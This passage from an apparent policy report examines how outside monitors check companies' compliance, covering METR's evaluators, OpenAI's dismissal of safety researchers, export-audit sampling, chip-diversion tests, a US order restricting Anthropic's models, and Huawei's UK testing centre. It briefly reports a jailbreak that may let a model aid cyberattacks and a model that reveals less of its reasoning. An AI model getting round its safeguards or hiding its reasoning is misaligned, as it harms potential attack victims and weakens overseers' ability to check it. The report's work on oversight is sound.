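Larger teams would help most, but few evaluators are available. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and placing six evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 of them. Anthropic cannot pay METR for a larger team, because METR does not accept money from AI companies. ZTE's agreement is a better model for a government-imposed monitor, because it lets the coordinator add staff at ZTE's expense if BIS agrees. An AI mandate could also require a review of the team's size before each major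 new model.

The six differ from bank examiners in more than number. Examiners work for the government, the bank does not choose them, and US law lets national bank examiners question a bank's officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing a federal examination is a crime. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and wrote the exclusions itself. Even strong legal powers and a large team do not guarantee that examiners will catch problems. JPMorgan had resident examiners in 2012, when a trading operation in London lost more than $6 billion.

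### Other duties that limit access

Even a cooperative company has legal duties that conflict with full access. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege, so private plaintiffs could then demand the document. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even if the outsider is a government agency. Companies therefore withhold privileged material and usually give the monitor a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. A retired judge or independent lawyer can read any disputed document and decide whether it is privileged.

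Privilege review is slow and expensive, and managers can abuse the privilege by copying a lawyer into ordinary correspondence. But privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a monitor can still ask an engineer what happened. Banks may give privileged documents to their federal supervisors without losing protection against anyone else, and Congress could extend that rule to government-appointed monitors. A federal judge can order similar protection in a case before the court, but that option isn't available for a settlement that never reaches a judge, such as BIS's with ZTE.

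Confidentiality agreements with suppliers can also limit a monitor's access, because they often cover chip designs, source code or prices that the company holds. Usually the company asks each supplier for consent, or the monitor signs the supplier's agreement too. Either way takes time, and a supplier may refuse. A monitor who signs dozens of these agreements could also be barred from telling the government about a violation, so each one needs an exception for reports to the agency. One argument for keeping HCSEC's staff on Huawei's payroll was that employees could already see material Huawei held under such agreements. Companies can avoid most of these problems in future by including consent to official monitoring in new supply contracts.

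Trade secrets are most at risk when the same firm monitors rivals, as METR does. The usual remedy is a separate team for each client, with separate files and a ban on discussing the work. This makes it hard to compare companies, although comparison is one of the main benefits of having a single evaluator. A small firm may also have too few people for separate teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of a team see the most sensitive items, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That works if those members can still tell their colleagues which conclusions to change.

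Information barriers between a monitor's teams do not stop outside attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in early May 2026 attackers who appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed its public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through a public website. METR (2026) reports that its safeguards include automated checks on new logins, escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Companies can reasonably require such measures before they open their systems to a monitor, provided they apply the same standard to their other contractors.

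If the company does classified work, the monitor may need security clearances. Only the government can grant them, the checks may take months, and most candidates must be citizens. The usual compromise is to clear a few members of the team and keep the rest out of the classified area. The cleared members then cannot tell their colleagues everything they know, and the government can end their access by withdrawing a clearance. If the company does only a little classified work, it may be quicker for the agency's own inspector to check it and tell the monitor whether the company followed the rules.

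The rules on deemed exports can also keep the monitor's own foreign staff away from the evidence. US permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign nationals under these rules. For other foreign staff, the monitor can apply for a licence in advance or keep controlled files in folders that only certain team members can open. Getting a licence takes time, and restricted folders may exclude the best engineer on the team. Hiring only citizens would be simpler, but it shrinks the pool of experts and may break US employment law. Carrying controlled files abroad on a laptop also counts as an export.

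### Recording obstruction

A company that wants to hinder a monitor seldom has to refuse anything outright. It can have an escort stand within earshot of conversations, remove awkward pages from a file, or reply after the relevant meeting. Each incident looks minor and has an innocent explanation, since escorts make sense in a dangerous or classified area and a busy lawyer may be late. The monitor can see the pattern only by recording these incidents from the first day.

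A workable procedure would be:

1. The monitor logs every request, with the date, the person asked, and when and in what form the answer arrived. The company can add its comments but cannot change the entries.
2. The mandate sets deadlines, for example two working days for existing documents and five for those that need legal review. Access to systems and logs is continuous and needs no request.
3. The monitor sometimes asks for a document that he or she already has from another source, and compares the two copies. A missing page then shows that somebody is filtering.
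4. An escort gives a name and a reason for being there, and stays out of earshot of interviews. The monitor logs each escort.
5. If the company misses a deadline, the monitor writes to a named senior executive. After two more working days the question goes to the agency, which decides within five.
6. The monitor tells the agency the same day if somebody blocks an interview, deletes a record or instructs employees not to talk.
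7. Each report gives the number of late, partial and refused answers, and identifies the conclusions they weaken.
8. Repeated delay costs the company money from the escrow account, on a scale the parties fix in the settlement.

METR already applies a version of step 7. Its November assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Disputes over access can start inside the company. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI managers disagreed in summer 2026 about how much METR should see when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI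 allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's technical contact.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, a news story had claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. The company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry.

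Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired believe they lost their jobs because of their contact with evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him this verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said that she had asked the company to remove her access and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking it to the press.

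OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR, whose story KJZZ ran as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also agreed with the researchers' call to keep working with outside assessors, and later in October it announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had assessed its safety systems.

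The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages leave no record that could clear an innocent employee. But because OpenAI has published no details, its remaining staff cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. In a post on X quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their phones. Such fear could harm an evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. In their letter, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers ask the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

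The monitor's mandate should list the approved ways to contact the monitor, at least one of them outside the company's systems, and state that employees may discuss any subject within the monitor's scope. The monitor, not the company, should keep the messages, so that the company has no reason to object to an unrecorded channel and an accused employee has a record to rely on. Company investigators should have to ask the agency before reading messages between an employee and the monitor.

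The ZTE agreement forbids retaliation against the coordinator, and a new mandate should extend that protection to people who talk to the monitor. Before dismissing any of them, the company should send its written reasons and evidence to the agency, which would have ten working days to object if the dismissal appears to result from contact with the monitor. The company could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems in the meantime. This safeguard would delay some justified dismissals, and a few employees might contact the monitor mainly to protect themselves from dismissal. The agency should therefore be able to block only retaliatory dismissals and should leave disputes about ordinary misconduct to the employer and the courts.

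## Checking compliance with export rules

Even with full access to a company's systems, a monitor needs a method for testing what the company did. The obvious starting point is the audit module in BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*, which dates from January 2017. BIS still offers the module to exporters, and in 2026 prescribed it for Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment.

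The module is a set of checklists under eight headings, and the auditor marks each item as working, missing, in need of revision or not applicable. BIS wrote it for companies that audit themselves, so most items are about whether a procedure exists. The *Guidelines* advise auditors to share their findings with the business units before finishing the report, partly to win their support. Monitors should ignore that advice, treat the checklists as a list of topics, and spend most of their time examining transactions.

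### From the product to the customer

The audit starts with classification. Most controlled products have an Export Control Classification Number, a five-character code that helps determine which destinations need a licence. The monitor gives an engineer the specifications of a sample of products and asks the engineer to classify them without seeing the company's classifications. Products close to a legal threshold deserve the most attention, because a small misstatement in their specifications can make a licence appear unnecessary.

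Next the monitor needs a complete list of transactions, because later tests will miss any sale left off it. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and BIS can see those filings, so it can give the monitor a list to compare with the company's order database. The filings do not cover re-exports, such as those from a Korean subsidiary to China, so the monitor also needs the subsidiary's own shipping records. It can use serial numbers to look for missing units. If a factory made 10,000 units, and sales and stock account for 9,800, the other 200 need to be explained. The list should also include emailed designs, repairs, laptops that staff carry abroad and foreign employees' access to controlled technology.

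The monitor then screens the customers again, using the government's lists as they stood on the shipping date. Checking names is easy, but a banned buyer can set up a shell company that is on no list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners, but warns that the results depend on the quality of the data. BIS also publishes a list of red flags, including a customer who declines routine installation, a freight company named as the final destination, and a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. Interviews with sales staff matter too, because BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind", for instance by discouraging customers from discussing how they will use a product.

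Where the company had a licence, the monitor checks that it kept to the terms on recipient, quantity, permitted use and any reporting duties. When several offices ship under one licence, the company can exceed the quantity limit without noticing, so the monitor adds up the shipments instead of only checking each one separately.

### From the customer to the building

To trace the goods, the monitor follows a sample from the purchase order through the invoice, the air waybill or bill of lading and the warehouse log to the building where the goods should be. Avellar and Grunewald rate this test as weak on its own because a moderately well-resourced smuggler can forge the papers. For AI chips, the monitor often can't follow the records all the way, because a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and the manufacturer is not liable for a later resale unless it had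 knowledge that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A monitor at the manufacturer also has no right to see a reseller's files, so the manufacturer should include that right in its sales contracts.

Visiting the building provides stronger evidence, but smugglers can prepare for a visit. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing machines. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check who is showing them around, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the equipment runs. Advanced AI chips also contain unique cryptographic keys that they can use to prove their identity when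 powered on.

Avellar and Grunewald describe cheaper tests for use between visits. BIS could pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy. An owner whose chips are already in China would struggle to do this. Alternatively, a server at a known location could measure how long a chip takes to reply, which puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The timing test works only after somebody has installed and connected the chip, and a smuggler may be able to distort the timing by rerouting traffic.

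Finally, the monitor compares the results with what the company told the government in its shipment filings, licence reports, voluntary disclosures and annual certificates, to check whether the company left out any problem it had already found.

The monitor should not assume that BIS has already checked the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,500. The export figure includes goods that needed no licence, so coverage of sensitive items was probably better. But BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open, some for years, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 other cases the check had gone badly or could not be done, yet BIS had not put the Chinese parties on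 its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. A monitor who reports a suspicious customer should therefore ask BIS what it did about the report.

### What a random sample can find

Most monitors cannot check every transaction, so they take samples. Suppose 1% of a company's transactions are unlawful and the monitor draws 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are lawful is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. The size of the company hardly matters as long as it has far more than 300 transactions, so a small team can audit a very large exporter for common violations, though rare ones are much harder to find.

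| Share of transactions that are unlawful | Chance that a random 300 include at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Finding no violations in a sample also doesn't rule out many violations overall. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) statistically selected 76 of the 17,801 licences that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years, and found that none broke the rules. If every licence was equally likely to be selected, the error rate could still be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence, or almost 700 wrongly approved licences.

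Deliberate diversion usually makes up a small share of transactions, and the people behind it try to make each one look normal. Suppose 1% of transactions are unlawful and the monitor checks 300 files at random. The chance of catching at least one unlawful transaction is 95% if the monitor recognises every bad file it checks, but only 26% if the forged papers are good enough that it recognises one in ten. If the company has kept a sale off the list from which the files are drawn, the monitor won't find it at any sample size.

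Targeted tests help because diverted shipments often have odd features, or red flags. Suppose 20 of a company's 100,000 transactions are unlawful. A random sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Now suppose 1,000 transactions have red flags, including 15 of the 20 unlawful ones. Testing 200 of those 1,000 gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one violation, provided the monitor recognises a violation on sight. The other 100 tests can go to a random sample of the remaining transactions, which is still necessary because a company that knows the red flags can avoid them.

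NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) argues against giving every distributor the same scripted audit. It assumes that a small share of bad actors handles a large share of the diversion, which is plausible but hard to measure. Good targets for a monitor include orders that staff released by hand after the computer blocked them, customers founded just after a new restriction, shipping routes that changed at the same time, and buyers whose buildings could not hold or power what they bought. Tips from employees can reveal a bad sale that sampling would miss. For the same reason, researchers cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) wanted BIS to set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling.

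### Applied Materials

On 11 February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, without a licence. BIS (2026) called the penalty its second-highest ever, and Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that it was the legal maximum. The company's own trade specialists had concluded that the shipments were lawful, so it did not need forged papers or shell companies to make them.

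The machines were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and until September 2020 sent them straight to SMIC without needing a licence. On 25 September BIS sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without changing the general rules. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company responded by part-building the modules in Gloucester, sending them with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and shipping them from there to SMIC. It completed 54 such re-exports, worth $118 million, between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS also charged two attempts, for a total of 56 violations.

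Applied Materials' Global Trade Group believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product outside the US export rules. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The regulations do exempt some foreign-made goods with a small share of controlled American content, often up to 25%, but Applied Materials had no foreign-made product to exempt. It had started production in Massachusetts for an order from SMIC and had sent nearly all the parts from there. Some modules went into storage in South Korea and left unmodified.

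BIS treated the company's reading as a misunderstanding. The company was openly applying for licences to send the same equipment directly from Gloucester, which supports that view. But it had begun planning the Korean route in spring 2020, in case the government restricted customers such as SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. The company expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales if SMIC went to a competitor, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. That pressure may have helped the company persuade itself that its reading was correct.

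An auditor who only followed the BIS module could have missed all this. The module covers whether the company can put a hold on a shipment to a banned party, and Applied Materials automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Staff lifted a block by hand whenever the shipment met the criteria on their "substantial transformation" checklist. The module does not cover who may lift a hold or on what legal grounds. A random sample would have turned up some of the 54 shipments, but each would probably have come with a completed checklist.

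A resident monitor would have had a better chance of catching this. The log of lifted blocks would have led the monitor to one customer, for whom the company was expanding a Korean plant that had mainly refurbished old machines. The pending licence applications would have prompted the monitor to ask why the same equipment needed a licence from Massachusetts but not from South Korea. An engineer could have pointed out that some modules sat untouched in storage. But the team would have needed a specialist in export law to recognise that the customs test did not apply. Stanton, the personal injury lawyer who monitored ZTE for the court, might well have accepted the company's explanation at first.

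The monitor should therefore ask the company to list the legal interpretations it relies on to ship without a licence, with the value of the sales that depend on each. If an interpretation is new or covers a listed customer, the monitor refers it to BIS, which can rule on it before the next shipment. A single ruling would have settled all 54 cases. The monitor should not decide the question personally, since that would mean acting as the company's legal adviser instead of checking its compliance. The drawback of referral is that BIS can be slow, and its delays over licences made Applied Materials hurry.

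BIS ordered Applied Materials to conduct two internal audits instead of imposing a monitor. The audits cover the company's 2026 and 2027 exports of chip-making equipment to or within China, and must follow the module that gives so little guidance on lifting a hold. BIS also issued a suspended three-year export ban, which it can activate if the company pays late or misses an audit deadline, but a bad audit result is not a listed trigger. In 2013 BIS went further and made another company hire an unaffiliated outside auditor, according to National Law Review's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Orders Company to Conduct External Audit*. An outsider seems more necessary for Applied Materials, since the company's own experts made the mistake and their colleagues will be checking their work.

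### Auditors hired by importers

A monitor at one exporter cannot follow goods through hundreds of foreign data centres, and BIS has few people to do it. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Grunewald, IAPS) proposes private auditors for this job. BIS would accredit the audit firms and approve their audit plans. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire an accredited firm, either as a condition of a licence or in return for a licence exemption. The auditor would make random visits, count the servers, examine a few closely and report suspected violations to BIS.

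According to Grunewald, BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The proposal calls for about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more visits to larger sites, to give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The programme would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price, and BIS would need six to 14 staff to run it.

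The cost estimate of $2.5 million a year looks low. At seventy visits a month, it allows about $3,000 per visit, which is not much for travel, a skilled inspector and the tests needed to expose a room of dummy servers. The proposal treats the estimate as an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. But even at ten times the estimate, the scheme would cost only 0.05% of the price of the chips, so the case for it does not depend on the exact figure.

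The incentives are a greater concern, because an importer who plans to divert chips will look for an auditor who is easy to fool. The proposal relies on BIS to prevent this through accreditation, approved audit plans and penalties for auditors who do not carry out their plans. An approved plan helps, since an auditor could not win clients by offering fewer visits than BIS requires. But Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and an export auditor could make every planned visit and inspect very little.

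BIS could keep the private auditors but adopt the Gujarat reforms, with random assignment, a fixed fee per chip paid from a common pool, and repeat visits by its own officers. A repeat visit is a fair test of an auditor's work if it follows within days, before the owner can plausibly claim to have moved the servers. Random assignment would weaken the competition on price and method that IAPS wants, though BIS could still reward firms whose findings are confirmed by repeat visits. The IAPS proposal would also let manufacturers act as auditors, which seems unwise where they would be inspecting their own customers.

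### Testing chips before they leave

The government's rules on chip exports already include one kind of private checker. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment before export. The laboratory picks a representative sample and confirms that the chips perform as the exporter described.

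The exporter chooses the laboratory, as a factory in Gujarat chose its auditor, but has much less to gain from a dishonest one, because anyone with the right equipment can retest the chip and the laboratory only has to confirm technical specifications. The laboratory must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then loses the case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory, so exporters have a reason to avoid one with a doubtful reputation.

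| | Resident monitor, as at ZTE | Export auditor, as IAPS proposes | Testing laboratory, under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | BIS | Importer, from firms that BIS accredits | Exporter, within criteria that BIS sets |
| Checks | The exporter's whole compliance programme | Where the goods are and who uses them | What the chip can do |
| When | Throughout a fixed term | Repeatedly, after export | Once, before export |
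| Can miss | Diversion by a customer's customer | Staged sites, or remote use of chips that stay in place | Everything that happens after the test |

The laboratory's certificate does not cover what happens to the chips in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to conceal who benefits. The rule relies mainly on the exporter's certificates to address that risk. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, and confirm that no military user will get access. A company's total exports of a given chip to China, measured by computing performance, may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States. BIS promises to confirm the relevant certificates by any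 method it considers appropriate. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) is nevertheless subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement".

A monitor at the exporter could recalculate the 50% limit from sales records in a few days. The list of remote users is harder to verify because the monitor would need allocation logs and bills from the Chinese buyer's cloud system. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating each customer's use by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. If the total for the declared customers falls far short of what the chips could have done, either the chips were idle or somebody undeclared was using them. The exporter would have to make access to these logs a condition of sale.

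### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models that never left the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, the same instrument BIS had used on Applied Materials, covering Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign persons anywhere in the world, even its own employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models on the evening of Friday 12 June (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

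The order followed an Amazon researcher's warning that a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, might help people use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that customers use such a model over the internet while its weights stay on American servers, so the order depends on treating a foreigner's access as a deemed export. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law supports this. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, the export regulations did not directly cover cloud access in general.

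Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

A monitor could have checked the total shutdown in an hour, by trying to reach the models from several kinds of account and confirming the time at which access stopped. Checking a ban that applies only to foreigners would be much harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. To test such controls, a monitor would need:

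- the register of user accounts, with the evidence of nationality or immigration status that the company accepted for each;
- logs showing which account used which model, when and from what network address, without the text of the conversations;
- the same logs from cloud platforms and other companies that resell the model, because their customers may never deal with the developer directly;
- staff records matched to internal access, including employees who can open the weights or use unreleased versions;
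- a log of every copy or transfer of the weights;
- the list of licensed or exempt organisations, with the date on which the company allowed or blocked each one;
- a record of every exception that staff made by hand, since such overrides were central to the Applied Materials case.

Even with all of this, the monitor could confirm only that the company applied its rules. A network address suggests where users are but not what passports they hold, and people share accounts. Under the letter of 26 June, the developer would have had to rely on each trusted organisation to say who its employees were. The monitor should sample accounts instead of requests, because a few heavy users can generate most of the traffic. It should then ask some of the organisations to show how they verified their staff.

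The data are also sensitive because a company could use nationality records to discriminate. The monitor should therefore view the records on the company's systems and take away only totals and exceptions. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could not have done this job because they have no access to customer data. An export monitor would need a separate government mandate and a team whose members could lawfully use the model.

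The government also has no established review to build on. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* describes the Commerce Department inspector general's finding that BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls work. BIS could begin by adding a section on remote access to its audit module, which covers foreign visitors and employees but was published before anyone sold access to a frontier model.

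## Checking compliance with security requirements

Unlike an export monitor, who searches for sales that broke a rule, a security monitor searches for weaknesses that intruders may not have exploited yet. A company's records can therefore look perfect while its systems are easy to break into. The fullest public account of such work is about HCSEC, Huawei's testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

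### Why the staff stayed with Huawei

Huawei became a major supplier to British telephone companies after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In 2010 it agreed to open a testing centre to reassure the government that its equipment did not threaten national security. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre, paid all its costs and employed its staff. But the centre's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Andy Hopkins, the centre's managing director until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. The staff grew from 21 in 2013 to 39 by 2019 and needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

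In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the centre in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The Register (2013) reported that the committee doubted Huawei's "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to run the centre. At least, it wanted stronger oversight and a bigger government role in choosing the staff.

Kim Darroch, then the UK's National Security Adviser, replied in December with a review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He accepted that having Huawei employ the centre's staff appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it was the best way to guarantee complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would also have been an obstacle for outsiders. If GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers, taxpayers might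 have to cover commercial losses.

Darroch strengthened the government's control. Previously, GCHQ could only veto appointments by refusing security clearance. It would now lead the appointment of senior staff and chair the selection panel. A new oversight board, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy, would set the centre's objectives and commission a yearly audit of its independence. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

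Huawei kept considerable influence over the search for Hopkins's successor. It drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and the two chose three candidates to interview. Huawei's global cyber security officer sat on the panel with two GCHQ officials. David Pollington, a security specialist from Microsoft, was chosen, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen. The written procedure required a unanimous decision and let Huawei's British subsidiary set the terms of employment. GCHQ could therefore block a candidate it distrusted but, unlike BIS at ZTE, could not appoint one whom the company refused.

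### Does the delivered software match the code?

HCSEC's analysts read source code, the text that programmers write. Network equipment runs a binary, which is produced from source code in a process called a build. Reviewing the source code protects a network only if the binary in the network came from that code. HCSEC therefore tried to build products itself and compare the results with the binaries that Huawei delivered. The two could differ, but every difference had to be explainable.

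HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a selection of the source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished resending it in 2017. Darroch had kept HCSEC's staff on Huawei's payroll mainly to secure complete access to the code, which the centre did not have. The board had also been too optimistic. In 2015 it concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, and a year later it was again confident in the centre's technical work.

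Even with the full code, HCSEC could not reproduce the binaries. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei examined four products from different product lines and found the same problem in each. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and outdated tools, some of which could produce a different result each time. After much work, HCSEC could reliably rebuild one product, but no British operator could use that version in its network. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds. GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had taken over its work on Huawei by 2018, still considered the matching work a special project for Britain and doubted that Huawei would keep it up.

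The code also had ordinary security flaws. In 2018 HCSEC evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

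Analysts also checked whether Huawei's programmers followed the company's rule against using certain unsafe functions to copy data in memory. For one common type of function, about 11% of the calls they counted were to unsafe versions. In some places, a programmer had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one. Searching the source code for forbidden names would have missed these cases, but the binary showed what the equipment would actually run. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* adds that some developers may have been hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

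NCSC used another simple method when the board met in Shanghai in June 2018. After Huawei presented its procedure for managing software components, NCSC picked one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search the live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of approved versions, including some with known flaws. Huawei had not known which component NCSC would choose, so it could not tidy up the records beforehand.

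Fixing problems took longer than finding them. In September 2017 NCSC found that many of the circuit boards in British networks depended on another company's operating system, which would lose normal support in 2020. Replacement work began 18 months later. Progress was easy to measure because it was tracked by the number of boards rather than by promises. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, a further 23% reached the end of their supported life, and 25% remained.

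HCSEC also had to test the repairs. In 2019 it found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband, and Huawei repaired them on time. But the repair added a command that switched off the equipment's additional protections.

### Clean audits and limited assurance

Every year the board hired Ernst & Young, which also worked for ZTE's court-appointed monitor, to check whether HCSEC could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors never found a major problem, but over the same period the board lost confidence in Huawei's engineering.

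| Year examined | Product evaluations | Ernst & Young's findings on independence | The board's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | Staff working before clearance, bonuses set by Huawei UK, budget approvals not recorded | Sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | No record of approval for the work plan or of all managers' approval for the budget | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Late delivery of equipment and code | Limited assurance, no material progress |
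| 2019 | 42 | Late deliveries, three reports that reached Huawei early, one wrong staff record | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Lapsed letter of authority, late deliveries, delayed clearances, missed progress meetings | Specific repairs on track, no overall improvement in quality |

The two results are compatible because the auditors examined HCSEC's budget, staffing, purchasing, planning and reporting, and Huawei's cooperation with it. They did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work, the security of its computers or the decision to let Huawei pay for it. A clean audit meant that Huawei was not interfering with the centre, which could still find Huawei's products poor.

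The audits led to useful changes. In the first year the auditors found that Huawei UK had been setting the annual bonuses of HCSEC's staff, and that HCSEC's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. The managers then gained the right to review the bonuses, though not to set them. In the 2019 audit Ernst & Young found three cases in which Huawei had received a report on a minor flaw before NCSC or the operators did. HCSEC changed its software so that Huawei's copy could not go out first.

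The British government paid for the audits, which was a good safeguard. But the chair and the Huawei deputy chair had to agree on the auditor, and the same firm did the work for at least seven years. The firm also rehearsed the main audit a few weeks beforehand so that HCSEC could correct problems. A rehearsal helps a new organisation, but after the first year it mainly gives everyone time to fix problems that the main audit would otherwise find. A government that copies this model should pay for the audit, but choose the auditor alone, replace the firm every few years and make some of the visits unannounced.

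### Why the findings did not change Huawei

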